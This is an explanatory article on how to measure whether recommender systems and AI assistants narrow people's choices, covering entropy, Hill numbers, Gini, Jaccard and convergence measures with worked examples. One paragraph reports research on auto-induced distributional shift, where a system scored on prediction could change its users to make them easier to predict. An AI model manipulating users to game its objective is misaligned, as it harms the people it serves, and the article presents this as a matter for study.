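# Measuring whether an AI system has narrowed human behaviour

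## What it means to say that a system has narrowed behaviour

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large catalogue to show a particular person. Streaming services use these systems for songs and films, shops for products, and navigation apps for routes. A chatbot does something similar when someone asks it for a restaurant or an essay topic, and an AI agent may make the choice itself. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, group recommendation systems and assistants as "recommenders", since both influence what people do next by suggesting things to them.

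People have had two different worries about these systems for years. One is the filter bubble, a term the activist Eli Pariser introduced around 2011, in which personalisation keeps each person inside a small region of content that already suits them. The other is homogenization, in which people with different tastes all end up with the same popular items. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) notes that Pariser gave no definitive framework for the filter bubble and that researchers still don't agree on how to measure it. Homogenization is also named inconsistently. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 articles and found the same outcome under several names, as well as distinct outcomes treated as one. Narrowing can serve as the general term, meaning that a system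 has caused behaviour to become less varied.

### Within one person, between people, and in total

Individual diversity is how varied one person's choices are over a stated period. A listener who plays thirty artists in a month, none of them much more than the rest, has high individual diversity for that month. The period needs to be stated because someone who plays one album a week, changing it every Monday, looks very narrow in any one week but quite broad over a year.

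Convergence, which much of the literature calls homogenization, is a rise in how similar different people's choices are to one another. Measuring it requires the histories of at least two people, and the researcher has to decide whose to compare. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) notes that a recommender that ranks items by popularity makes all users more alike, while one that works from a social network makes connected users more alike. A network-based recommender could make friends within each circle more alike while the circles stay very different from one another.

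Pooled diversity is how evenly everyone's combined choices are spread across the available items. A shop can calculate it from sales totals without knowing who bought what.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) includes an example that shows why nobody should report one of these quantities as if it were another. A platform has four users and four pieces of content, A, B, C and D. At first, each user consumes one item, and no two users share one. Then a recommender leads all four users to each consume both A and B. Each person's range has doubled, but all four users now have identical consumption. The platform's total consumption, which was spread evenly across four items, is now limited to two. An analyst who looked at each user separately would correctly report that the system had broadened consumption, while an analyst who had only the platform's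 totals would correctly report that it had narrowed consumption.

The table shows the example from Holtz and colleagues, followed by three other combinations built from the same four users and four items.

| Before | After | Individual diversity | Similarity between people | Pooled diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A; B; C; D | AB; AB; AB; AB | rises | rises | falls |
| A; B; C; D | ABCD; ABCD; ABCD; ABCD | rises | rises | unchanged |
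| AB; AB; AB; AB | A; B; C; D | falls | falls | rises |
| AB; BC; CD; DA | A; A; A; A | falls | rises | falls |

Most people who hear that a system has narrowed behaviour probably imagine the bottom row, where everyone ends up with the same single item. When all four users take up the whole catalogue, they also become identical, but the pooled figure stays the same, so anyone who has only sales data would miss the change.

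The pattern in which individuals narrow and also grow apart occurs in real data as well as in toy examples. Holtz and colleagues ran a field experiment on Spotify in 2019 in which some users saw podcast recommendations that a model had personalised using their music listening, and others saw podcasts popular in their demographic group. Among users who streamed at least one podcast, individual diversity was 11.51% lower with the personalised recommendations, while diversity across users was 5.96% higher. Holtz and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which a recommender left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher and reduced aggregate diversity. They attribute the disagreement to differences in measures, algorithms and settings, so it is unclear how much of it reflects real differences in behaviour and how much reflects the choice of measure.

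Researchers call the pattern in which each person's consumption broadens while total consumption narrows the diversity paradox, though the two changes are arithmetically compatible. *Social Physics* (2026) presents this pattern as a general effect of recommendation systems, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The Spotify result is evidence against it, and Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, list some studies in which individual consumption broadened under recommendation and others in which it narrowed.

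### Compared with what would have happened

The claim that a system has narrowed behaviour is a causal one. It compares what people did with what the same people would have done without the system, or with a different one.

A system has narrowed someone's behaviour if that behaviour is less varied than it would have been without the system. Suppose a listener played 40 artists in January, a music service switched on its recommender in February, and she played 30 artists in June. If she would still have played 40 without the recommender, it narrowed her listening by ten artists. But if a new job would have cut her listening to 25 artists anyway, the recommender broadened it by five. Her listening history is the same in both cases. Nobody can observe how many artists she would have played without the recommender, so researchers have to estimate that number from other people, other periods or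 a model, and each of these estimates can be wrong.

People may narrow their behaviour even without a recommender. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), a theoretical paper, seeks to explain an earlier finding that film viewers moved into an ever smaller part of the catalogue even without recommendations, and were less likely to do so with them. Its explanation is based on what people believe about things they have not tried. A recommendation gives a viewer information about unfamiliar films, so she explores more. It also coordinates what different viewers choose, so recommendations can make people more alike even as they broaden each person's range. A researcher who studied only the recommender's users would have seen their range shrink month after month and blamed the recommender, although it was slowing the decline.

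The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion, even in a simulation where the researcher controls everything. Barlacchi and colleagues compared the end states of runs in which simulated users took the recommender's suggestions more or less often, and more reliance could appear to go with broader individual consumption. When they held reliance fixed and followed the runs over time, individual diversity fell under every recommender they tried. The comparison across runs measures the effect of more reliance, while the decline within a run mixes that effect with whatever else changes over time, including, in their model, simulated users returning to things they have already bought.

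A claim that a system has narrowed behaviour also needs to specify the counterfactual, because behaviour without the system may differ from behaviour with a simpler one. In the Spotify experiment, the control group still saw a shelf of ten recommended podcasts, so the result compares personalised suggestions with popular ones and does not show how either compares with no suggestions. *Social Physics* describes marketplaces, navigation systems and generative assistants as interventions on a huge scale that often lack an untreated control group. Even when a platform withholds the system from some users, Pappalardo and colleagues warn, everyone else's choices still affect them indirectly.

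### Exposure, behaviour and preference

Exposure, behaviour and preferences can each become less varied, and writers easily confuse them. Exposure is what a system shows a person. Behaviour is what the person does, such as clicking, buying or listening. Preferences are what the person wants. Evidence about one is not evidence about the others without further argument.

If a feed shows someone fifty cooking videos and one about chess, and she watches only the chess video, her exposure is concentrated on cooking but her behaviour on chess. An auditor who recorded only the feed would conclude that she was confined to cooking. Anwar and colleagues study the items users consume rather than the items recommended to them, because how users responded to recommendations changed the results considerably. Researchers usually cannot infer exposure from behaviour either. Pedreschi and colleagues observe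 that datasets typically record what users chose but not what the platform had recommended to them just before.

People's behaviour can be a poor guide to their preferences. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will move it out of reach. In their model, a person has an impulsive part that reacts to the next item and a forward-looking part that holds the person's actual preferences, and a platform that records only behaviour can serve people badly even when its operators want to make them happy. A user who now watches one kind of clip for two hours a night may therefore still want as wide a range of things as before.

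Behaviour can also converge when preferences don't change. Chaney and colleagues fixed every user's preferences at the start of their simulation, and the users' choices still grew more alike. They add that real recommenders may also leave underlying preferences unchanged, especially over short periods.

A change in exposure also does not guarantee a change in what people think. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes naturalistic experiments in which narrow YouTube recommendations had limited effects on political polarization. The experiments measured political attitudes over a short time, so they do not rule out slower effects or effects on viewing habits. Still, the result means that narrow recommendations alone are not proof of narrower opinions.

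Researchers could instead ask people what they want, but *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that people may report their preferences inaccurately and that the wording of a question can sway the answer. The paper also describes a difficulty with systems that keep learning from their users. When such a system's predictions of its users improve, an observer cannot easily tell whether the system has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether the system has led them to behave in the way that raises its score.

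### The feedback loop and algorithmic confounding

That difficulty comes from the feedback loop, in which a system shapes people's choices and then learns from them. For example, a shop trains its recommender on last month's purchases. The recommender ranks the products and shows each customer the top few. Customers buy some of them, partly because they were shown them, and those purchases are added to the data for the next round of training. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a policing simulation by Ensign and others, in which a program sends officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime. Officers find crime where they are sent, their reports go back into the program, and the program sends still more officers to the same districts. Eventually, the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembled the historical record.

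Algorithmic confounding is the mixing of people's preferences with a system's past influence in the data recorded under that system. A user's preferences affect her choices today directly, and also indirectly, because her earlier choices shaped what the system now recommends. The record of her choices does not separate the two effects. *Algorithmically confounded*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives a simple example. Facebook once had an unusually large number of users with about 20 friends because it encouraged people with few friends to add more until they reached 20. Someone unaware of this could have mistaken the pattern for evidence about the natural size of a social circle. The section compares online behaviour to behaviour in a casino, from which one can learn something about people only by taking the casino's design into account. In a study of narrowing, the "before" data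 are often no less confounded than the "after" data, because an older recommender was already running when the platform collected them. Chaney and colleagues ask platforms to at least log details of the recommender they are running along with what users do.

There is also reason to suspect that the loop might favour narrowing. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Their experiments establish that the incentive exists, but only in toy environments designed to make such a shift possible, so they don't show whether any deployed system has changed its users in this way.

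### Why less variety is not yet harm

Some of the variety in people's behaviour comes from searching for what they like, and a system that shortens the search removes that variety. A listener who does not know her own tastes may sample thirty genres in a month and enjoy only five. If a recommender then leads her to those five, she is better off, even though her individual diversity has fallen sharply.

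Convergence can also be innocent if some items are better for nearly everybody, because people who learn which ones they are will choose them more often. In the model that Anwar and colleagues use, for example, an item's value to a user is its quality, which is the same for everyone, minus the distance between the item's genre and the user's taste. Chaney and colleagues agree that homogenizing effects are "not inherently bad". They therefore compare each recommender with an ideal one that has exact information about what every user would value, and count only the similarity beyond what that ideal produces. In their simulation, repeated retraining produced excess similarity without a matching gain for users, and the users who did worst tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

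People may be doing better or worse when variety falls, and the diversity figure does not show which has happened. Calling a case of narrowing harmful therefore requires a separate measure of how well people's choices served them. Time spent on the platform is the most readily available measure, but it is a poor one because, in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, sessions can grow longer while people get less out of each one.

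## Measuring the range of one person's choices

A person's choices become less varied if she chooses fewer different things or puts more of her choices into the same few things. Counting the different things detects only the first change. Someone who plays one song 97 times and three others once each has played four songs, as has someone who plays four songs 25 times each. Most measures of individual diversity therefore use the share of choices that falls in each category. To calculate these shares, the researcher sorts everything a person chose over a stated period into categories, then divides the number of choices in each category by the total.

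### Entropy and the effective number of categories

Shannon entropy turns the shares p₁, p₂, … of all the categories into one number:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The result is in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A category the person never chose adds nothing to the sum.

Jost's *Entropy and diversity* (2006), a paper on measuring species diversity, describes entropy in bits as the smallest average number of yes/no questions needed to identify an item picked at random. For example, a listener's plays might be half rock, a quarter jazz, an eighth folk and an eighth classical. Someone guessing the genre of a random play could ask whether it is rock, then jazz, then folk. This takes one question half the time, two a quarter of the time, and three otherwise. The average is 1.75 questions, and the entropy is 1.75 bits. If she later plays only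 rock and jazz, with shares of 0.75 and 0.25, her entropy falls to 0.81 bits.

Differences in entropy are hard to interpret because entropy is a logarithm. Jost points out that eight equally common species have an entropy of 3 bits and sixteen have 4, although almost any biologist would call the second community twice as diverse. He therefore converts entropy to an effective number, which is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy. It is 2 to the power H if H is in bits, or e to the power H if H is in nats. The listener goes from about 3.4 effective genres to about 1.8. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) makes the same conversion for people who comment in online communities, so someone who divides her comments evenly among k communities has an effective number of k. The 11.51% fall that Holtz and colleagues found on Spotify is a fall in average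 entropy, so it does not mean that people used 11.51% fewer categories.

The inverse Simpson index is another effective number:

1 / Σ pᵢ²

The sum in the denominator is the probability that two random choices fall in the same category. Economists call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). The listener's inverse Simpson index falls from 2.9 to 1.6.

The plain count of categories and both effective numbers come from one formula, (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), whose results ecologists call Hill numbers. Setting q to 0 gives the count, setting it to 2 gives the inverse Simpson index, and letting it approach 1 gives the effective number from entropy. A higher q gives more weight to the categories a person uses most. *On Location Relevance and Diversity in Human Mobility Data* (2020) applies Hill numbers to the places people visit, where the choice of q can decide the result. Suppose someone makes 50%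 of her visits to her home and 30% to her workplace. The other 20% are split evenly among twenty places at first, and among only four after she installs a navigation app. The count falls from 22 to 6, but the inverse Simpson index falls only from about 2.92 to 2.86.

| Her other visits | Number of places | Effective number from entropy | Inverse Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 places, 1% each | 22 | 5.1 | 2.92 |
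| 4 places, 5% each | 6 | 3.7 | 2.86 |

She has lost most of the variety in her outings, but the inverse Simpson index has hardly moved, because home and work dominate it.

Studies of many people also need an average, and Jost advises averaging the entropies before converting them to effective numbers. Suppose one person uses a single category and another divides her choices evenly among sixteen others. Their effective numbers are 1 and 16, which average 8.5. Pooling their choices with equal weight gives an effective number of only 8, so the average person appears more diverse than the group. Their entropies, 0 and 4 bits, average 2 bits, which converts to an effective number of 4. The pooled figure is then twice the individual one, as it should be for two people who share no categories.

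### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the counts are. It is the average absolute difference between the counts of all pairs of items (including each item paired with itself), divided by twice the average count. It depends heavily on whether the calculation includes items the person has never chosen.

Suppose someone has chosen two items five times each, then tries two new items once each. Her entropy rises from 1 to 1.65 bits and her effective number of items from 2 to 3.1, so her choices have broadened. But a Gini coefficient computed only over the items she has chosen rises from 0 to 0.33, which looks like narrowing. It rises because her counts were equal before and are now two fives and two ones. If the catalogue holds ten items and the calculation includes those she has never chosen, her Gini coefficient falls from 0.80 to 0.73, which indicates broadening,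 as entropy does.

The version restricted to consumed items gives a coefficient of 0 both to someone who plays a single song a hundred times and to someone who plays a hundred songs once each. Barlacchi and colleagues use this version to measure individual diversity in their simulation, and they warn that one of the falls they found in the coefficient comes from people spreading their attention differently over familiar items, not from exploring. The coefficient is better suited to studying repetition. *Headphones on the wire* (2017) uses it to show that a large proportion of listeners concentrate their plays on a few of the songs they know, so the average number of plays per song describes their listening poorly.

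Including the whole catalogue removes the paradox but puts most people's Gini coefficients in a small range near 1, since nobody samples more than a small fraction of a large catalogue. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared Washington Post readers who saw an AI-written answer above their search results with readers who saw only the results. The average reader's effective number of topics was 5.55 with the answers and 4.58 without, a difference of 21%. The Gini coefficients were 0.940 and 0.953, a difference of just over 1%. Both measures indicate a wider range of topics with the answers, but someone who saw only the Gini coefficients might well dismiss the effect as trivial.

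### Counting how different the items are

Entropy, the inverse Simpson index and the Gini coefficient all treat any two categories as equally different. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) compares a listener who splits her time equally between two Beatles songs with one who splits it equally between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Both listeners have an entropy of 1 bit.

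Rao's quadratic entropy corrects this by using a distance dᵢⱼ between every pair of items, from 0 for identical items to 1 for completely different ones:

Q = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs, and Q is the average distance between two random choices. If the Beatles songs are 0.1 apart and the other two are 0.9 apart, Q is 0.05 for the Beatles listener and 0.45 for the other. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, show that 1/(1 − Q) is an effective number, which here is 1.05 songs for the Beatles listener and 1.82 for the other. When every pair of different items is at distance 1, this number equals the inverse Simpson index. *Understanding Musical Diversity via Online Social Media* (2016) applies Rao's approach to listeners on the music site Last.fm, once with genres and once with subgenres.

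With millions of songs, nobody can specify every distance by hand. Anderson and colleagues instead use an embedding, which represents each song as a list of numbers, or vector, so that songs that often appear in the same playlists have vectors pointing in similar directions. Their generalist-specialist score, or GS-score, takes the average μ of the vectors of all the songs a person played, with each song j weighted by its number of plays wⱼ. It then averages the similarity between each song's vector sⱼ and μ:

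GS = Σ wⱼ cos(sⱼ, μ) / Σ wⱼ

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high score therefore means the listener is a specialist, with a narrow range. A listener who plays two songs equally often scores 0.71 if the songs' vectors are at right angles, and close to 1 if the songs are nearly identical.

Anderson and colleagues report a correlation of −0.77 between the GS-score and entropy over genres. The negative sign is expected, but each measure leaves about 40% of the variation in the other unexplained, so the two can easily give different results for the same person. Anderson and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.60 between the GS-score and a Gini coefficient over genres. That sign is odd, because specialists ought to have high values on both. It would make sense if the coefficient covered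 only the genres each person had played, or if "Gini" meant the Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σ pᵢ², which rises with diversity.

A measure based on an embedding can falsely show narrowing if the embedding is retrained during the study. If a recommender leads people to play two songs together, they may start putting both in the same playlists, and the retrained embedding will place the songs closer together. A listener who keeps playing exactly the same music would then appear to have narrowed. Spotify retrains its embedding every day, but Anderson and colleagues used the version from a single day for consistency. Any comparison over time should use one fixed set of distances, preferably from before the system was introduced.

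### Choosing the categories

The right categories for measuring a person's range depend on which kind of narrowing is the concern. If a listener used to play ten jazz pianists equally and now plays ten artists from ten genres equally, her effective number of artists is still 10, but her effective number of genres has risen from 1 to 10. A reader who moves from one newspaper's politics coverage to that of ten newspapers has a wider range of publishers but the same range of topics. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, an audit of a news app, Park (2026) measures diversity over news categories and publishers and notes that category diversity is not the same as diversity of viewpoints.

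The measured range depends on how finely the categories are divided. If a researcher splits every category into two equal halves, the effective number doubles and the entropy rises by one bit, though nobody's behaviour has changed. Real catalogues divide some areas more finely than others. If a music service has forty subgenres of electronic music and three of folk, someone who explores folk will look narrower than someone who explores electronic music to the same extent. And if the service adds new labels halfway through a study, its users' choices will appear to broaden unless the researcher applies one set of labels to the whole period.

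Measuring range by category requires a rule for counting items with several labels. In the podcast experiment, Holtz and colleagues used thirteen categories and divided each stream evenly among the podcast's labels. A person who streams only one podcast, with two labels, therefore has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as someone who splits their streams evenly between a comedy podcast and a sports podcast. About 68% of the podcasts had only one label, which limits the problem.

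Researchers also need to decide what counts as a choice. Lee and colleagues count the AI answers that the Post displayed as well as the articles readers opened. When they counted only opened articles, they found no statistically significant difference in how concentrated individual readers' topics were. A displayed answer is closer to exposure than to behaviour, so their main result supports the claim that readers were shown more topics better than it supports the claim that they chose more.

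### Heavier use can look like broadening

Someone who has made one choice has an entropy of zero, however wide her interests. After two choices, it is at most 1 bit. Entropy calculated directly from observed shares is too low on average, and the fewer choices she has made, the larger the error.

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the size of the error. Let p stand for the person's true shares, meaning the probabilities behind her choices, and p̂ for the shares observed in N choices. The entropy of p̂ equals −Σ p̂ log p minus a term called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p̂ is from p and is never negative. The first part is correct on average, because p̂ is correct on average. The estimate therefore falls short by the average divergence. For large N this is approximately half the sum of each share's sampling variance, p(1 − p)/N, divided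 by p. That is half the sum of (1 − p)/N, and since the K shares add up to 1, the shortfall is about

(K − 1) / 2N nats

With 13 categories, measured entropy is too low by about 0.3 nats at 20 choices and 0.03 nats at 200. If a recommender raises someone's listening from 20 podcasts a month to 200 without changing her tastes, her measured entropy will rise by about 0.27 nats and her effective number of categories by about 31%. The same error can hide a real narrowing.

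Several datasets show the pattern that this error would produce. In music and shopping data, *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020) finds that the average effective number of categories per person rises with consumption, and attributes this to people having more opportunities to explore. *Creative Community Demystified* (2017) divided users of Behance, a site where designers post their work, into three groups by number of projects. Entropy over topics differed greatly between the lowest and middle groups (an effect size of 0.84) but negligibly between the middle and highest (0.11). Sampling error also shrinks quickly at first and then slowly as the sample grows. People who do more may really try a wider range of things, and these comparisons cannot separate that explanation from sampling error.

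The error also affects how people are labelled. *Editorial Trajectories in Wikipedia Reflect Underlying Hyperlink Structure* (2026) calls an editor a specialist if her diversity is no higher than that of someone who divides her edits equally between two subject communities. An editor who has edited only one article so far therefore counts as a specialist, whatever she edits later.

Some measures are biased in the opposite direction. *Follow the guides* (2021) divides the number of different songs a person has played by her total plays. This ratio falls as people listen more, because they return to songs they already know. A recommender that merely increased listening could therefore raise entropy and lower this ratio in the same people.

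### Correcting for the number of choices

The simplest correction, Miller–Madow, adds back the missing (K − 1)/2N. K, the number of categories a person might have chosen, is unknown. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) sets it to the number she chose at least once, which is too small if some of her interests don't yet appear in her choices. Using the platform's full list of categories can be worse. For one choice among 13 categories, it would add 6 nats, although the highest possible entropy is only 2.6.

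Other corrections estimate how much of a person's taste has not yet appeared in the data. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) surveys several of them, and *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) proposes an alternative to the direct calculation with a smaller error. None of them can recover much from a handful of choices. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) reports that the direct calculation becomes reliable only when choices far outnumber categories. It cites an earlier proof that the worst-case error of both the direct calculation and Miller–Madow does not shrink to zero if the number of choices grows only in proportion to the number of categories. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested these corrections on a related measure in neural networks. With very sparse data, Miller–Madow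 produced impossible negative values, while the other corrections failed without that warning. A correction that is large compared with the effect under study suggests that the data are too sparse.

Another approach adds an imaginary choice or two, called pseudo-counts, to every category so that none is empty. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* warns that badly chosen pseudo-counts can do worse than no correction. For example, if a person streamed five podcasts, all true crime, adding one imaginary stream to each of the 13 categories raises her effective number of categories from 1 to almost 10.

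Equalising the number of choices is often safer. Park compared the articles an app recommended with the much smaller number that people clicked. For each user, he repeatedly drew a random sample of as many recommendations as the user had clicks and recalculated the diversity. The gaps between recommendations and clicks shrank, but clicks remained more concentrated, with an HHI 0.082 higher among users with enough data. The same method works for one person's choices before and after a system arrives. A researcher can draw 50 choices from each period many times and compare the average diversity. Lee and colleagues also equalised volume and still found less concentrated topics among readers with AI answers.

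Anderson and colleagues instead rank each person's GS-score among people who listened about as much in the same month. The ranks are useful for comparing users but unsuitable for detecting narrowing across a whole platform, because everybody's rank stays the same if everybody narrows together.

The inverse Simpson index is easier to estimate from a small sample than the total number of categories. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) shows that the index depends on how quickly new categories appear in the first few draws, while the total depends on what would appear in an endless sample. If a person made nᵢ of her N choices in category i, then Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)] is correct on average for the probability that two of her choices fall in the same category, as long as N is at least 2.

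People who made no choices need separate treatment. The formula gives them an entropy of zero, the narrowest possible score, although they have no range to measure. In the experiment by Holtz and colleagues, personalised recommendations led more people to try podcasts, so entropy rose when everyone was included but fell when people who streamed nothing were left out. Leaving them out means the two groups are no longer strictly comparable, because the recommendations influenced who remained in the analysis. Holtz and colleagues say that the 11.51% figure is not a causal effect on individual users.

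### Choosing the length of the window

A short window contains few choices, which increases sampling error. A long one combines narrow phases. A listener who switches to a new album every Monday has an effective number of 1 album in any week and 52 over a year. If she plays each album equally often, Jost's rule for combining communities of species gives the yearly figure as the weekly figure multiplied by the effective number of distinct weeks. A researcher can then report both how varied her listening is in a typical week and how much it changes from week to week, since a recommender could narrow either one without the other.

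Each measurement window should also include every weekday the same number of times, so Anderson and colleagues use the first 28 days of each month. Even with that much data, the correlation between people's GS-scores in one month and the next was 0.72, which they take as a sign of remaining noise. The correlation between scores a year apart was 0.56. A drop in one person's score from one month to the next is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

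Some studies measure everything a person has consumed so far, instead of separate time windows. The number of different items can then never fall, and entropy tends to rise early on because the record is getting longer. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025), which tracks each listener's entropy over groups of similar music, leaves out the beginning of the record when it averages the changes. Cumulative measures also respond slowly. After five years of varied listening, six months of a single genre will barely change the result, so separate windows of equal length are better for detecting a change when a system is introduced.

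### Which measures to report

The effective number from entropy is a sensible default when people make many more choices than there are categories and the categories are reasonably distinct. It weights each category in proportion to its use, and its unit is easy to explain. The inverse Simpson index is more reliable when there are only ten or twenty choices per person, and it is also useful for checking whether one or two categories are crowding out the rest. It would probably miss people giving up their occasional interests, as in the navigation app example, but the number of different items in samples of equal size would show this.

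Rao's quadratic entropy and the GS-score are preferable for large catalogues with many near-duplicates, provided the distances between items come from a source that the system under study has not altered. A Gini coefficient over consumed items helps measure repetition, but it needs to be reported with the number of different items. Otherwise, a lower value may mean either that someone has spread their choices more evenly or that they have dropped everything except their favourites.

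Comparing two measures can also show what kind of change occurred. If a listener's effective number of artists holds steady while Rao's measure falls, she is playing as many artists as before, but they are more alike. If the number of different items falls but the inverse Simpson index does not, she has dropped rare choices and kept her main ones. Leinster and Cobbold recommend calculating the effective number for every value of q and plotting the results as a curve. If the later period's curve is below the earlier period's at every q, the conclusion that choices narrowed doesn't depend on how much weight rare choices get. If the curves cross, a researcher could support either conclusion by choosing q to suit it. Fixing the main measure, the categories and the time window before looking at the results helps prevent this.

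## Measuring whether people's choices are becoming alike

If a thousand listeners each play a different set of ten artists a month, and a year later they all play the same ten, each person's listening is as diverse as before, but the group has converged completely. The usual measures of convergence compare people in pairs, each person with the group's average, or the group's combined totals before and after. These measures can give conflicting results about whether people have become more alike.

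### Overlap between two people

The Jaccard index of two people is the number of items both have chosen, divided by the number that either has chosen:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the two people's sets of items. If one person has watched films 1 to 10 and another has watched films 6 to 15, they share five of the fifteen films, so their index is 0.33. The index is 0 for people with nothing in common and 1 for people with identical sets.

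Barlacchi and colleagues average the index over every pair of users. Their Amazon data covered 1,021 users, or 520,710 pairs. On a platform with millions of users, a random sample of pairs is enough to estimate the average.

The index doesn't reflect how often people choose each item. Two listeners who have played only songs X and Y have an index of 1, even if one plays X 99 times out of 100 and the other plays Y 99 times out of 100. The highest possible index is also low when one person has chosen far more items than the other. Someone with 10 items and someone with 100 cannot have an index above 0.1, even if all 10 are among the 100. The average index can therefore rise simply because light users have come to choose as many items as heavy users.

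A higher index can also be an improvement if people are finding items that suit nearly everyone. In the model in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, users without recommendations stay close to what they have already tried, each in a different area of the catalogue, so their choices overlap less than would be best for them. Some of the increase after a recommender is introduced may bring the overlap closer to that level.

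### Neighbours and strangers

An average over all pairs can hide strong convergence within small groups. Suppose a hundred people belong to ten circles of ten friends. Everyone in a circle comes to choose exactly the same items, and no two circles share any. Each person has an index of 1 with their nearest neighbour, but the average over all pairs is 0.09, because only 450 of the 4,950 pairs are within a circle.

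Chaney and colleagues therefore measure local and global convergence separately. For local convergence, they pair each user with the user most similar to them in the recommender's internal representation. For global convergence, they pair users at random. In both cases they compare the pair's index with the same pair's index under ideal recommendations. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a simulation tool and uses it to repeat the local measurement, also stresses that the comparison must use the same pairs. A recommender that ranks items purely by popularity represents all users identically, so everyone ties for nearest neighbour and the local and global figures cannot differ.

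Without access to the recommender's internal representation, an analyst might choose as each person's neighbour whoever shares the most items with them. This biases the measured similarity upward by a large amount, because it selects the largest of many chance overlaps. Suppose everyone chooses ten of 100 items at random. Two random people will share one item on average. But in a group of 1,000, a person's best match will almost always share four or five, for an index of 0.25 or 0.33. In a group of 100, the best match will usually share three or four. A platform that grew from 100 to 1,000 users would therefore appear to show local convergence even though everyone was still choosing at random. Choosing the pairs from data collected before the measurement period avoids this bias.

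Local and global convergence can also happen together. *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014) studied whether personalisation was splitting internet users into separate groups and found no sign of it. Anwar and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the distance between users fell both within clusters of people with similar preferences and across clusters. Comparing only people within the same cluster could not have ruled out fragmentation.

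### Distance from the average person

Another approach uses each person's profile, meaning the share of their choices in each category, and asks how far it is from the group's average profile. Holtz and colleagues do this in their Spotify experiment with a formula from Aral and Dhillon, which they call intragroup diversity:

ID = (1/n) Σⱼ [1 − cos(Γⱼ, Γ̄)]²

Γⱼ is person j's profile, Γ̄ is the average of all n profiles, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. If everyone has the same profile, every cosine is 1 and the result is 0. A fall in intragroup diversity is supposed to indicate convergence.

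Because the formula uses shares, it can distinguish the two listeners who play the same two songs in opposite proportions. It also needs only one comparison per person, so it is quick to calculate for a large platform. But intragroup diversity can rise when people's choices become more alike. Suppose five people listen only to category A and five only to category B. Everyone is at a distance of 0.29 from the average, and intragroup diversity is 0.086. A recommender then leads three of the B listeners to switch to A. The mean Jaccard index over categories rises from 0.44 to 0.64, as it should, since eight of the ten people now have the same profile. Intragroup diversity also rises, to 0.115, as if people had become less alike. This happens because the average profile has moved towards A, which leaves the two remaining B listeners at a distance of 0.76, and squaring the distances gives those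 two almost all the weight.

The formula also has a maximum that depends on the number of categories. The cosines average at least the length of the average profile (the square root of the sum of its squared shares). With thirteen categories, that length is at least 1/√13, or 0.28, which it reaches when all the categories are equally popular, so intragroup diversity cannot exceed 0.72. Holtz and colleagues report 0.710 for their control group and 0.753 for their treatment group. The second figure is above the maximum, so they probably calculated something slightly different from the formula they print. The direction of the difference between the groups may still be right, but a reader cannot tell from the formula exactly what the 5.96% increase measures.

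### How the three levels fit together

Entropy provides a measure of convergence that fits exactly between individual diversity and pooled diversity. Let pᵤᵢ be the share of person u's choices that go to item i. If each of the n people counts equally, the pooled share of item i is the average p̄ᵢ = (1/n) Σᵤ pᵤᵢ. Substituting this average for the first p̄ᵢ in the pooled entropy gives

H(p̄) = −Σᵢ p̄ᵢ log p̄ᵢ = −(1/n) Σᵤ Σᵢ pᵤᵢ log p̄ᵢ

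The logarithm of p̄ᵢ equals log pᵤᵢ − log(pᵤᵢ / p̄ᵢ). Replacing it splits the sum in two:

H(p̄) = (1/n) Σᵤ H(pᵤ) + (1/n) Σᵤ Σᵢ pᵤᵢ log(pᵤᵢ / p̄ᵢ)

Pooled entropy equals mean individual entropy plus the divergence between people. This divergence is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each person's shares from the pooled shares, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The divergence is zero only if everyone divides their choices among the items in the same proportions. For n people, it reaches its maximum, log n, when no two people have any item in common. In bits, it is roughly how many fewer yes/no questions someone would need to guess a random choice if they knew who made it.

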